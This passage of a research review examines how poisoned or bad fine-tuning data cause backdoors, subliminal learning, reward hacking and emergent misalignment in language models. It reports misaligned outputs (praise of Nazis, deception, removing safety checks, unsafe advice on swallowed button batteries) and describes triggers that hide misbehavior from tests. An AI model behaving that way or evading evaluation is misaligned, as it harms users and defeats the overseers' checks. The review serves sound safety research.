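Reversed letters therefore do harm fastest and irrelevant answers slowest. For both kinds of reversal, most of the change happened somewhere below 25%, the lowest dose tested. That dose is about 2,800 examples, each used five times in training. A few hundred examples or fewer can be enough to create a backdoor, so reversed text might have its effect at far less than a quarter of the data.

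Scaria and colleagues turned the reversed answers back around before scoring correctness and grammar. A model that wrote perfectly backward would have lost nothing, so the low scores mean that the models adopted the backward format but could not use it well. Reversing letters is probably harder than reversing words because of how text is split into tokens. A common word is often a single token, but its letters in reverse order split into several rare ones, so the model has to produce sequences it has hardly ever seen. Reversing only the word order keeps the familiar tokens.

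It is harder to explain why reversing a quarter of the training data led models to reverse nearly all their answers. A model that imitated its training data would reverse about a quarter of them. The judge counted any jumbled order as word reversal, which may have inflated the share of answers counted as reversed. Models' trouble with tokens explains why their backward answers are poor, but not why they would prefer the minority format.

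The slow spread of irrelevant answers is easier to understand. Even when 75% of the answers are irrelevant, they have nothing in common, so no particular wrong answer becomes likely. The right answer depends on the question and can remain the most likely response until no right answers are left in the data. Consistent with this, the similarity between the models' answers and the reference answers stayed at roughly 75–85% up to a 75% dose and fell to 3–15% at 100%. As with Llama and the junk posts chosen by quality, a minority of good data preserved most of the ability.

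Counterfactual answers follow a rule that a model can learn, which is to keep the format and contradict the content. Larger models learned it better, which Scaria and colleagues call a "capability curse". Bowen and colleagues also found that larger models pick up more bad behavior from the same poisoned data. "Curse" is a slightly odd word, though, since these models did what fine-tuning is meant to make them do. Phi-4 Mini lost the most accuracy, partly because it started with the highest, at 96.6%.

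The starting scores come from models that were not fine-tuned on this dataset, so the fine-tuning itself may cause part of each drop. The drop for reversed letters is too large for this to matter much, but it could matter when a low dose of irrelevant answers lowers accuracy by only a few points.

### Damage as a power law

These experiments start at a dose of 20% or 25%, but developers usually face much smaller amounts of bad text. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* examines how the damage shrinks with the corrupted share. The researchers pretrained models with 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters on C4 with corrupted documents mixed in. Each corrupted document had an odd string of characters followed by random text or, in a second set of runs, a French passage. They measured general damage, using perplexity on clean text, rather than the backdoor's effect.

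For each corrupted share, written ε (epsilon), they compared a model with a clean one of the same size at the same point in training:

Δ = perplexity of the corrupted model / perplexity of the clean model - 1

If the clean model has a perplexity of 20 and the other 21, Δ is 0.05, or 5%. The measurements roughly followed a power law,

Δ ≈ C × ε^a

where C and a are constants fitted to the results. Unlike the threshold curves for random facts, this curve has no dose below which the effect disappears. The fitted exponent was generally not a whole number. It drifted during training and, at the end of the planned training, was higher in larger models.

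The exponent determines how much a developer gains by filtering. Halving ε cuts the damage fourfold if a is 2, but by only about 29% if a is 0.5, because 0.5^0.5 is about 0.71. Suppose that a corrupted share of 10% raises perplexity by 8%:

| Corrupted share | Rise if a = 2 | Rise if a = 1 | Rise if a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 8% | 8% |
| 5% | 2% | 4% | 5.7% |
| 1% | 0.08% | 0.8% | 2.5% |
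| 0.1% | 0.0008% | 0.08% | 0.8% |

If damage grows with the square of the share of bad text (an exponent of 2), a filter that removes 90% of that text leaves only about 1% of the damage. With an exponent of 0.5, the same filter leaves nearly a third.

### Why a smooth problem predicts an exponent of 2

Take a model with a single parameter θ. On clean data its loss is θ²/2, which is lowest at θ = 0. On corrupted data the loss is (θ - 1)²/2, which is lowest at θ = 1. Training on a mixture minimizes

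(1 - ε) × θ²/2 + ε × (θ - 1)²/2

and the minimum is at θ = ε. So the corrupted data pull the parameter away from its best clean value by an amount proportional to their share. The clean loss is flat at the bottom, however, and a shift of ε raises it by only ε²/2. That is 0.005 at a 10% share and 0.00125, a quarter as much, at 5%.

The researchers prove that this holds for any number of parameters, provided that the losses are smooth enough to write as power series and the clean model sits at a proper minimum. The exponent must then be a whole number, and it is normally 2. If training stops before the minimum, the clean loss still has a slope at that point, which adds a term proportional to ε and makes the exponent 1 at very small doses.

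### How rare examples produce a fractional exponent

Suppose some of the most informative clean examples are rare. A learner that gives them full weight benefits from them, but it also lets an extreme corrupted example do a lot of harm. The learner can limit this harm by capping the influence of every example at some level τ. Lowering τ reduces the harm each corrupted example can do, but it also loses more of the information in the rare clean examples.

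The best cap rises as the corruption level ε falls. A higher cap recovers more of the rare clean information but also increases the harm that each remaining corrupted example can do, so the damage shrinks more slowly than ε².

The researchers work this out exactly in a simplified model, a linear regression in which each example carries information about only one parameter. The chance that a clean example has a strength above t is t^(-q), so a smaller q means that more of the information is in rare, strong examples. If each parameter has only a few examples, the damage is, up to constants,

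τ^(-q) + ε × τ²

The first term is the loss added by capping the clean examples. The second comes from parameters that receive a corrupted example and have too little clean data to outweigh it. The number of these parameters is proportional to ε, and each moves by about τ, which adds about τ² to the loss. With q = 2, the best cap is ε^(-1/4), which makes the damage 2 × √ε. Halving the share from 1% to 0.5% therefore reduces the damage from 0.20 to 0.14, a 29% reduction that corresponds to an exponent of 0.5. For other values of q, the exponent is q / (q + 2).

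The result changes if every parameter has many examples. Corrupted examples are then averaged with plenty of clean ones, so they shift every parameter slightly instead of a few parameters a lot. The damage becomes

(τ^(-(q - 1)) + ε × τ)²

With q = 2, the lowest possible value is 4 × ε, which gives an exponent of 1. In general, the exponent is 2 - 2/q, which approaches 2 as strong examples become rarer. The researchers' simulations matched both formulas. At q = 2, the fitted exponent moved from 1.0 to 0.5 as they varied the number of examples per parameter.

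### From the simplified model to language models

The exponent of 0.5 comes from the simplified regression with q = 2 and was not measured in a language model. The regression caps the influence of individual examples, but language-model pretraining has no such cap, so the researchers propose that training time plays a similar role. Training quickly adjusts the combinations of weights that strongly affect the loss and takes much longer to adjust those that barely affect it. Stopping after a time T therefore leaves the slower combinations partly unlearned, much as a cap would. As training continues, the model learns more from the rare clean signals, but corrupted data also gain influence over these slower combinations.

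This gives a power law only if there are enough nearly flat directions. The researchers estimated the distribution of these directions in a model with 168 million parameters and found support for this condition. The rest of the argument depends on several assumptions that they have not tested. One is that training lasts about as long as the two effects take to balance. That time depends on ε, but developers normally fix the length of training without knowing how much of the data is corrupted.

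There may be a simpler explanation for some of the measured exponents. At a fixed training time, the researchers' own formula for language models contains only terms in ε and ε². A sum of the two can easily look like a fractional power over a limited range. Take an invented curve,

Δ = ε + 10 × ε²

The formula gives damage of 0.075 at a corrupted share of 5% and 0.6 at 20%. The damage rises eightfold while the share quadruples, as it would under a power law with an exponent of 1.5. A term proportional to ε, the corrupted share, also makes sense because the total amount of text is fixed. The corrupted model therefore saw less clean text, which by itself slightly harms a model that is still improving. Exponents below 1 need a different explanation, such as a curve that is starting to level off.

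Testing smaller doses could help distinguish these explanations. Between 0.5% and 2%, the invented curve has an apparent exponent of about 1.1, which gets closer to 1 as the share shrinks. In the simplified regression, by contrast, the exponent falls below 1 at very small shares, because each parameter then receives at most one corrupted example. For this reason, the researchers warn that the law they measured may not hold at arbitrarily small shares. A developer who has measured the damage at 5% and 10% therefore can't safely use the fitted exponent to predict the damage at 0.01%.

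## Harmful advice and insecure code: when misbehavior spreads

Corrupted text mostly lowers a model's ability, but bad examples on one narrow subject can change how a model behaves on subjects the examples never mention. This effect is called *emergent misalignment*. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code containing a security flaw that the user hadn't asked for and wasn't warned about. They then asked it questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 20% of the answers were misaligned. Models trained this way praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice.

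Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control datasets. In one, the same requests had secure answers. In the other, the answers were just as insecure, but the users asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Neither dataset made models broadly misaligned, so the flaws in the code don't explain the effect by themselves. Dubiński and colleagues later found, however, that GPT-4.1 models trained on the second dataset gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the test questions used similar classroom wording, although GPT-4o models hardly ever did.

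### Three reasons for a flat start

All the answers in the original dataset were insecure. Later studies mixed good and bad answers to find out how many bad ones it takes, and their thresholds range from 10% to more than 75%. These figures are hard to compare, because a dose curve can be flat at low doses for different reasons:

- A threshold in *learning* means that training on less than this dose doesn't give the model the tendency at all.
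- A threshold in *expression* means that the model has the tendency at lower doses, but the test prompts or settings don't bring it out.
- A threshold in *detection* means that bad answers do occur at lower doses, but the test draws too few answers or scores them too coarsely to reveal them.

Retesting the same trained models can separate these explanations. If other prompts bring out misbehavior at a lower dose, the models had already learned it at that dose but didn't show it on the original questions. If a larger sample of answers to the original questions reveals misbehavior at a lower dose, the first sample was too small to detect it.

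### Why one threshold is 25% and another 75%

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found that training GPT-4o on wrong advice about health, law, cars and other subjects also makes it broadly misaligned, while training it on correct advice about the same subjects does not. They then varied the share of bad answers in sets of 6,000 examples. With subtly wrong health advice, misalignment appeared at a share of 25%. With insecure code, it appeared only at 75% and was mild.

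Part of this gap probably comes from the test. About 23% of its 44 questions were about health, and none of its categories was programming, so the test was closer to the health models' training data than to the code models'. The code models also tended to answer with code, which the grader did not count as misaligned.

The datasets differed in how the researchers produced them as well as in subject. The form of the examples can matter a lot. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), rewriting advice as coding tasks, or coding tasks as advice, greatly reduced misalignment even though the content stayed the same. So the 25% and 75% thresholds apply to these two datasets on this one test, not to health advice and code in general.

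### The feature that rose at 5%

Wang and colleagues also examined the models' activations with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many features, most of them inactive at any moment. One feature, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, responds most strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and suppressing it made misaligned models behave better.

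Strengthening the feature also made the original model better at predicting the bad answers in the training sets. This suggests why the effects of narrow training spread. GPT-4o had already learned from its pretraining text how such characters talk, and activating this feature is an easy way to make bad advice more likely, but the feature also affects answers on many other subjects.

In the mixtures, the feature became noticeably more active at a dose of 5%, for both code and health advice, while the misalignment score was still zero. In a separate test, code models began to write insecure code at lower doses than it took to produce broader misbehavior. Training therefore changed the models at doses well below 25% or 75%. Those figures could mark where the models start to show misalignment or where the tests start to detect it, and the published scores aren't enough to tell which.

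Another of their results supports the idea that the 44 questions miss some misbehavior. Models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks scored zero on the questions, but on other tests they were more likely to deceive users and remove safety checks. The toxic persona feature was more active in the GPT-4o model that had learned to cheat than in a version trained on honest solutions.

### The claim that 10% is too much

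In *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples about code, finance, health or law, with 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the answers wrong. They conclude that performance and safety already drop dramatically at 10%.

Their own results don't support the conclusion. In the results section, they describe the effects of 10–25% wrong data on subject performance and moral alignment as insignificant. Moral alignment visibly worsened only when more than 75% of the answers were wrong, and with code it didn't worsen at any dose. In finance, health and law, most of the loss in performance came between 75% and 90%. Scaria and colleagues saw a similar pattern with irrelevant answers.

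The claim about 10% seems to come from comparing the fine-tuned models with the original GPT-4o, which answered 96–100% of the test questions acceptably. Ouyang and colleagues plot that model as the point for 100% correct data. They did not fine-tune a model on correct answers alone, so any drop between that point and the next includes the effect of fine-tuning itself.

Health advice had an effect at 25% in one study and only above 75% in the other, although both used the same model and the same number of examples. One likely reason is that the studies sampled answers differently. Ouyang and colleagues set the temperature to 0, so the model always picked the most likely next token. A model that would give a harmful answer 10% of the time in normal use may then never give one, because a harmless answer is more likely. Wang and colleagues drew several answers per question, so they could see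 misbehavior while it was still rare. If this explanation is right, the 75% figure is the threshold for detecting misbehavior at temperature 0, and drawing a few dozen answers per question at a normal temperature would lower it.

### The same 300 bad answers without good ones

When bad answers are a small share of a mixture, the model sees few bad answers and many good ones. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) trained a model on bad answers alone. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open model, on bad career advice from the collection that Wang and colleagues created. After training on all 5,900 examples, the model gave misaligned answers to 44 broad questions about 45% of the time. After training on a random 5% of the examples (295), the rate was slightly higher.

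In the GPT-4o mixtures, a 5% dose also meant 300 bad answers, but with 5,700 good ones alongside them, there was no measurable misalignment. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different models, subjects and judges. Still, the difference between zero and 45% suggests that the low-dose mixtures contained enough bad answers to cause misalignment. The good answers probably suppressed it, as one would expect for a behavior without a trigger.

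Paulo and colleagues saw little misalignment when they trained on 1% of the bad career advice, or 59 examples. The training schedule contributed to this apparent learning threshold as much as the data did. At 16 examples per update, 59 examples make only four updates, and the learning rate was still rising to its full value during the first ten. When the researchers repeated the examples to match the number of updates in the full run, the most influential 1% produced most of the full effect, while the least influential 1% still produced hardly any.

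The choice of examples also mattered when bad advice made up 5% of the data. The researchers estimated how much each example contributed to misaligned answers by comparing the weight changes from training on it with those that would make such answers more likely. One selection of examples led to a misalignment rate of up to 60%, and another to only 20%.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) also found that the amount of training matters. Models learned the bad task first and became broadly misaligned later, so stopping early usually avoided the broader problem while keeping over 90% of task performance. Where early stopping wasn't possible, a lower learning rate removed about three-quarters of the misalignment. Only 2 of the study's 12 open models became misaligned consistently, and both were very large. But every model that Paulo and colleagues tested became misaligned, including some with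 1 to 3 billion parameters. So for some combinations of model and data, even a dose of 100% may not cause broad misalignment.

### Misaligned answers without harmful data

The lowest dose at which harm becomes visible also depends on what counts as a misaligned answer. The usual judge scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and a coherent answer counts as misaligned if its alignment score is below 30. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) varied its alignment cutoff between 50 and 90. The misalignment rates changed, but models that looked worse after fine-tuning still looked worse at every cutoff. The cutoff therefore matters little for judging whether training did harm, but it matters more for finding the lowest harmful dose, which depends on the rate itself.

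Fine-tuning on harmless data can also produce answers that count as misaligned. A second 2026 paper titled *Position*, about the evidence in misalignment research, fine-tuned models on unusual but harmless preferences. After training on aesthetic preferences, 54 of 918 coherent answers (5.9%) counted as misaligned, as did 47 of 1,039 (4.5%) after training on a taste for toilet humor and similar subjects. An earlier study measured about 4% after training on insecure code. A rate of 5% is therefore evidence that bad examples did harm only if a model trained on matched good examples scores clearly lower.

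### Code-like prompts bring the misbehavior back

Dubiński and colleagues mixed the original insecure code with ordinary chat in which GPT-4.1 gave helpful and harmless answers. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures from 0% to 100% insecure code, with three runs per dose, and asked the eight questions from the original study 100 times each. They then repeated the test with the same questions, which had nothing to do with code, but added an instruction to fill in a template and write the answer as a Python string.

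| Share of insecure code | Prompt | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 90% | ordinary | at most 0.4% | at most 2.1% |
| 20% | code-like | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | code-like | 25.0% | 43.3% |

The researchers call it *conditional misalignment* when a model misbehaves broadly, but only on prompts that resemble the bad training examples. Each rate is based on about 2,400 answers, enough to detect a rate of a few tenths of a percent. The near-zero rates on ordinary prompts are therefore real, but they reflect a threshold in expressing the misbehavior, since the same models misbehaved in about a quarter of their answers once the format changed.

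With code-like prompts, GPT-4o's misalignment rate rose by less than three points between 20% and 90% insecure code, so most of the rise came before 20%. Even models trained on 5% insecure code showed some misalignment. Other reminders of code, such as embedding the question in a web application or mentioning that the user is a Python programmer, also raised the rate. DeepSeek-V3.1, a model from another developer, gave similar results with insecure code and with bad security advice. For the security advice, the cue was a request to explain things to a complete beginner.

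Ordinary questions revealed no misalignment at 90% insecure code here, although Wang and colleagues saw mild misalignment at 75%. The results differed because the good examples were different. Wang and colleagues mixed insecure code with secure code and included no chat, so at a 75% dose three-quarters of the coding answers were bad. In the mixtures with chat, the good examples were all chat answers, so every coding answer was bad at every dose.

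This fits the interpretation suggested earlier for backdoors, that a model learns how often bad behavior follows a particular kind of prompt. Even when insecure code made up a fifth of the whole training set, bad behavior followed 100% of the prompts that looked like code and none of the ordinary chat prompts. If this interpretation is right, the share of insecure code in the whole set hardly matters, which would explain why both curves are so flat. A direct test would be to give code-like prompts to models trained on different mixes of secure and insecure code. Their misalignment should then rise more gradually with the share of insecure code.

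*Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that diluting harmful data with benign examples has little effect when the cue is an explicit trigger. Qwen 2.5 14B, fine-tuned only on harmful medical data, gave misaligned answers 22.8% of the time with the trigger and never without it. With the largest amount of benign data, the rates were 18.5% and 0.5%. The misbehavior was confined to the trigger even without benign data, whereas the backdoor that Pallakonda and colleagues studied required clean examples for this. How well a trigger contains misbehavior therefore seems to vary from case to case.

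Training on good data afterwards gives similar results, though the evidence is thinner. Wang and colleagues found that 35 updates on secure code, using fewer than 200 examples, removed almost all measured misalignment from a model trained on insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues instead used up to 10,000 harmless chat examples. GPT-4o then gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary prompts, and 0.41% of its answers to code-like prompts were misaligned. That is about ten answers out of 2,400, on two of the eight questions, and is very low compared with the rates in the mixtures.

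### Poisonous fish recipes

In the mixtures of code and chat, good and bad examples differed in format as well as subject. Dubiński and colleagues therefore built a dataset of recipes only. Recipes for fish and seafood included a poisonous ingredient, such as oleander leaves in baked cod, and all other recipes were safe. The poisonous recipes made up 10%, 20% or 30% of the training set. The researchers asked each of the eight test questions in an ordinary version and a version set at sea.

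After training with 20% poisonous recipes, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to 8.7% of the prompts from a bored user on a fishing trip and 4.3% of those about making quick money in the maritime industry. The rate was 1.4% for a question about guests for a seafood dinner party, which amounts to a few answers at most. The ordinary versions of all three questions produced no misaligned answers, although zero out of 100 is still consistent with a true rate of about 3%. The fishing trip result is therefore good evidence of conditional misalignment, but the dinner party result adds very little.

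The rate of misaligned answers at sea rose with the share of poisonous recipes. According to the main text, ordinary questions drew no misaligned answers at any dose, but the detailed results contradict this. GPT-4.1 gave some misaligned answers to several ordinary questions at a 10% dose, and more at higher doses. The fish cue therefore made GPT-4.1's misbehavior more frequent but did not fully confine it to questions with the cue. This exception to the pattern shows that ordinary questions can sometimes reveal a problem at a low dose.

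### Single questions that rise and fall

Misalignment averaged over eight questions rose steadily with the share of insecure code, but on some individual questions it did not. In one question, the user offers to grant the model a single wish, whatever it takes. With code-like prompts, GPT-4o's misalignment on this question was highest at an intermediate share of insecure code and lower at higher shares. On other questions, misalignment appeared suddenly above some share.

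To check whether these shapes were noise, Dubiński and colleagues trained six models instead of three at doses of 20%, 50% and 90%. The 95% confidence intervals at the peak and the low point still didn't overlap. This is better evidence for a non-monotonic curve than most studies offer, but the researchers looked at many curves and singled out the unusual ones, which makes chance findings more likely. Six runs also give only a rough idea of how much results vary between runs, so the intervals may be too narrow.

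If the dip is real, dilution can't be the whole explanation, because dilution alone should never make misbehavior more common as bad examples are removed. The next section examines whether the contrast between good and bad examples could cause this rise and fall. The dip could also lead someone who tested only with the wish question to conclude that a model trained on 90% insecure code was safer than one trained on a smaller share.

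### Measuring with and without reasoning

Kaplan trained copies of Qwen3.5-9B on the mixtures of correct and harmful medical advice described earlier. This model can write out its reasoning before it answers or skip this step. Kaplan tested each copy in both modes instead of changing the prompt.

The main test measures whether the model would turn down chances to gain more resources, access or influence than its task requires. It has 30 questions, each worded six ways. Another language model classifies the answers, and an answer counts as aligned only if the tested model declines the chance.

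Kaplan checked how far the results could be trusted in several ways:

- In the *null test*, every model answered every question twice. The two sets of answers come from the same model, so any difference between them is noise. It was typically about 3 percentage points. In 40 such comparisons, the 95% interval excluded zero twice, exactly as often as chance would predict.
- In the *paired design*, each comparison uses the two models' answers to the same question in the same wording. Some questions tempt every model more than others do, and pairing keeps these differences out of the result. The margins of error come from resampling whole questions, not single answers.
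- *Repeat runs* trained a second model on the same data with a different random seed. With reasoning on, the share of aligned answers at a 75% dose was 1.2 points below the zero-dose model in one run and 2.3 in the other. At 100%, it was 12.1 and 12.4 points below.

The null test covers only the randomness in the answers, so it can't replace repeat runs, which also capture the randomness in training.

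In the table, the fall is the percentage-point drop in aligned answers compared with the model trained only on correct advice. The medical columns show how often the model gave harmful answers to 240 medical questions that weren't in its training data.

| Harmful share | Fall, reasoning on | Fall, reasoning off | Harmful medical answers, reasoning on | Harmful medical answers, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
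| 25% | 0.0 | 4.7 | 0% | 8% |
| 50% | 0.9 | 15.0 | 0% | 25% |
| 75% | 1.2 | 30.4 | 2% | 42% |
| 90% | 8.7 | 36.1 | 4% | 51% |
| 100% | 12.1 | 42.9 | 7% | 54% |

The threshold between 75% and 90% disappears when the same models answer without reasoning, so it is a threshold in whether the models express the behavior. Llama 3.1 8B, which has no reasoning mode, fell by 18.6 points at 75% and 30.6 points at 100%, much like Qwen with reasoning off.

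With reasoning off, the fall of 4.7 points at the 25% dose cannot be distinguished from zero, because the test could reliably detect only falls of about 8 points or more there. This threshold reflects the limit of what the test could detect. The training had already changed the model at that dose, since harmful answers to the medical questions rose from none to 8%.

Individual points are also less precise than the smooth curve makes them look. Kaplan measured the 75% model without reasoning in three experiments and found falls of 30.4, 20.9 and 22.9 points. Kaplan ran the tests with reasoning on different servers for different doses, which can shift results by up to 3 points. Neither problem changes the main finding, because the gap between the two modes at 75% is around 20 points or more in every experiment.

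### How reasoning hides the shift

Reasoning makes every version of the model more aligned, so scores cluster near 100% and the differences between them shrink. A rough calculation shows that this clustering can't explain the result. Suppose each answer depends on a hidden inclination that follows a normal distribution, and reasoning shifts it by the same amount in every model. Without reasoning, 87.8% of answers were aligned at a zero dose and 57.4% at a 75% dose. Reasoning raised the zero-dose model to 96.6%, and the same shift would raise the 75% model to about 80%. The drop between the two doses would then be around 16 points, but Kaplan measured about 1.

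A little reasoning can hide much of the shift. At a 75% dose, the fall was 20.9 points without reasoning and 4.7 points with at most 256 tokens of it, even though most of those runs were cut off before the reasoning finished. At a 100% dose, 256 tokens only halved the fall, from 39.8 to 20.4 points, and longer reasoning reduced it slightly more.

Kaplan also replaced the reasoning with 256 tokens of repeated dots or one repeated sentence. At a 75% dose, the fall was about 15 points with either filler, compared with 22.9 with no reasoning and 4.7 with real reasoning. The content of the reasoning therefore accounts for much of the reduction in the fall. It is uncertain whether filler helps at all, because its difference from no reasoning was statistically clear in only one of four comparisons.

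One possible explanation is that the training examples contained no reasoning, so they mainly changed how the model answers without reasoning. Another is that reasoning gives the model's original safety training more influence over the answer. Fine-tuning on the same medical answers with reasoning included would help distinguish the two, because the hiding should disappear if the first explanation is right. The model doesn't seem to plan something harmful and then cover it up, since at a 75% dose, misaligned reasoning came before an aligned answer in only 6 of 349 cases.

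Kaplan also put 100 harmful medical exchanges into the original model's prompt instead of training on them. The model's answers to the self-interest questions hardly changed, and it gave no harmful medical advice, but it often ran out of tokens before answering. Kaplan ran this test only with reasoning on, which hid most of the effect of training, so the exchanges might still affect the answers when reasoning is off.

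Many applications shorten or switch off reasoning to save time and money. A model trained on data that is three-quarters harmful could pass a safety test with reasoning on and then misbehave in one of these applications.

### Can internal readings replace better questions?

Readings of a model's activations don't depend on its final answer, so they could reveal a change that no test question brings out. In Kaplan's Qwen models, a reading for power-seeking reached 20% of its full shift at a 25% dose, 49% at 50%, 71% at 75% and 94% at 90%. This nearly linear rise matches the models' behavior with reasoning off.

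The readings are less reliable for telling whether a change is harmful. Fine-tuning on correct medical advice didn't make the model's answers any less aligned, yet it moved the power-seeking reading about twice as far as the harmful answers then did. Two models trained on the same fully harmful data with different seeds also differed by 16% of the full shift, so the 20% measured at the lowest of these doses is barely larger than the difference between seeds.

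The power-seeking reading had not changed at a dose of 7.5%, whereas the toxic persona feature in GPT-4o rose at 5%. The models and methods differ too much to say which result is more typical. The toxic persona feature seems more specific, since it separated all the misaligned models that Wang and colleagues examined from the aligned ones, which included models trained on correct advice.

Both studies trained on narrow data, which may make internal changes unusually easy to see. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that narrow fine-tuning shifts a model's activations even on unrelated text, enough to reveal what the training was about. Mixing in ordinary pretraining text removed most of this trace. The mixtures with a 5% dose contained only code or only health advice, so they can't show whether the toxic persona feature would still rise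 if the bad answers were mixed into more varied training data.

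## When adding clean data strengthens an unwanted behavior

In most of the experiments so far, clean data diluted an unwanted behavior, confined it to certain prompts or made little difference. But Clarke and colleagues found cases where a model learns nothing from a set of poisoned examples alone, yet learns a backdoor from them when clean examples are added for contrast. They call this *homeopathic learning*, after the pseudoscientific belief that diluting a remedy makes it stronger.

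### A German habit hidden in lists of numbers

Their main experiment relies on *subliminal learning*, in which a model picks up a trait from another model through data unrelated to the trait. In the usual setup, described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), researchers tell a "teacher" model that it is obsessed with cats and have it continue sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained only on these numbers sometimes ends up preferring cats too. According to *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), the instruction shifts the teacher's activations in some direction, and a student that learns to predict the teacher's output learns to shift its own activations the same way. The original study found that this works only if teacher and student start out as the same model.

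Clarke and colleagues told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, then had it write lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept a response only if it was a plain list of 5 to 10 integers, so the student models' training data contained no German text. For the clean examples, the same model wrote lists without the German instruction, for users with other names or no name. The researchers then asked each student ten ordinary questions, such as a request for a short story, with and without the name Michael.

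A student trained on 5,000 poisoned lists never answered in German. With 100,000 clean lists added, it answered in German to 72.0% of the prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. Each figure comes from three runs with 50 answers each, so the true rate behind a result of zero could be as high as about 2%, which is still far below 72%. A smaller model, Gemma-3-4b-it, went from 0% with 15,000 poisoned lists alone to 98.7% with the largest amount of clean data.

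*Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) reports that subliminal learning usually takes tens of thousands of examples, so it isn't surprising that 5,000 poisoned lists did nothing by themselves. But adding more poisoned lists was much less effective than adding clean ones. With 100,000 poisoned lists and no clean ones, Qwen answered in German at most 4% of the time, and about as often for names it had never seen in training as for Michael.

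The non-monotonic curve mentioned earlier comes from the same experiment, with the training set fixed at 30,000 lists. The rate peaked at 58.7% at a 30% dose and was zero at both ends, so 9,000 poisoned lists mixed with 21,000 clean ones produced the behavior, while 30,000 poisoned lists alone did not. In a second, independent set of runs, the rate at a 30% dose was 36.7%, and the peak was 46.0% at a 35% dose. Teachers that answered in Spanish or French also produced curves with zeros at both ends and lower peaks, around 30%. The rise and fall is therefore well supported, but the height and exact position of the peak are not.

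### Old bird names, gamed tasks and mislabeled digits

The effect might be specific to subliminal learning, so Clarke and colleagues also looked for it in data without a hidden signal from a teacher. They used archaic names of American birds from a book published in 1838. Fine-tuning on such names can make a model behave as if it were living in the 19th century. Schneier on Security's *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* gives the example of a model that cites the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. In the poisoned examples, someone named Michael asks for a bird and gets an archaic name, while in the clean examples, James or Alice asks and gets a name from the same book that is still in use.

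Another experiment uses *inoculation prompting*, which means requesting the unwanted behavior during training so that the model learns to show it only when asked. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on math answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. This training would ordinarily make the model do both everywhere. When the researchers put "You always speak in Spanish" in front of every training example and left it out of the test, the model answered in English but still often used capitals. They suggest that the instruction makes Spanish answers less surprising, so training does less to change the model's general behavior.

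The method requires developers to know in advance which behavior they want to prevent, as noted in a post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog. Dubiński and colleagues found that the inoculation prompt can become a trigger for broad misbehavior, as can harmless prompts that resemble it, even ones with the opposite meaning.

Clarke and colleagues tested whether clean data makes this worse. Their poisoned examples show *reward hacking*, scoring well on a stated measure without doing the task properly. In one, the user asks for a definition of a genetic algorithm and promises to score it by its share of technical terms. The answer is little more than a list of such terms. Each poisoned example had an inoculation prompt saying that the only goal was to pass the grading script. The clean examples had an ordinary prompt and used the untrained model's own answers to similar tasks. The researchers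 then measured misaligned answers to general questions.

They also trained a small network to recognize handwritten digits. The poisoned examples were digits 0 to 4 with a white patch in one corner, all labeled 7. The clean examples were digits 0 to 4 without the patch, labeled correctly. The training data also included correctly labeled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s without the patch. They tested whether adding the patch to a 5, 6, 8 or 9 made the network classify it as a 7.

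| Experiment | Poison alone | Poison with clean data | Same mixture, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number lists (5,000 poisoned, 100,000 clean) | 0% | 72.0% | 0% |
| Bird names (600 poisoned, 20,000 clean) | 8.1% | 71.9% | about 6% or less |
| Reward hacking (970 poisoned, or 194 with 776 clean) | 6.7% | 15.7% | 4.5% |
| Digits (500 poisoned, 9,000 clean) | 9.8% | 60.5% | at most 0.3% |

The first three rows are for Qwen3-8B. The bird-name rates are probably too high, because the language model that judged the answers was lenient. When the researchers checked 220 Gemma answers that the judge had counted as 19th-century, only 55.5% had a coherent persona. Many of the others contained stray archaic details, but these also appeared only when the prompt mentioned Michael.

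The increase in the reward-hacking experiment is smaller but more worrying because the answers were harmful. One answer told a worried relative that button batteries are safe for a child to swallow. The training set always had 970 examples, and replacing four-fifths of the bad examples with good ones made the model more than twice as likely to misbehave under the inoculation prompt. Each rate comes from the point in training where that run misbehaved most, which inflates the rates slightly. A model trained only on clean examples reached 5.4% when measured this way, compared with 4.3% before training.

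### Which clean data produce the effect

Clarke and colleagues found that the longer training that comes with adding clean examples doesn't explain the German answers. A student that trained on the 5,000 poisoned lists for as many steps as the largest mixture required never answered in German. The researchers didn't repeat this check for the smaller mixtures. In the digits experiment, the number of steps was fixed, so with clean data added, the network trained on each poisoned digit about 8 times instead of about 38, yet the backdoor became six times as effective.

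The German answers depended on the names that served as the trigger. When the researchers removed these names from all the number lists, the rate of German answers fell to 0% in each of nine settings, including some where it had exceeded 90%. Without a trigger, clean lists only dilute the poisoned ones. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) started with 10,000 number lists that carried a preference for an animal and replaced some of them with neutral lists. The student's preference weakened as the share of neutral lists grew.

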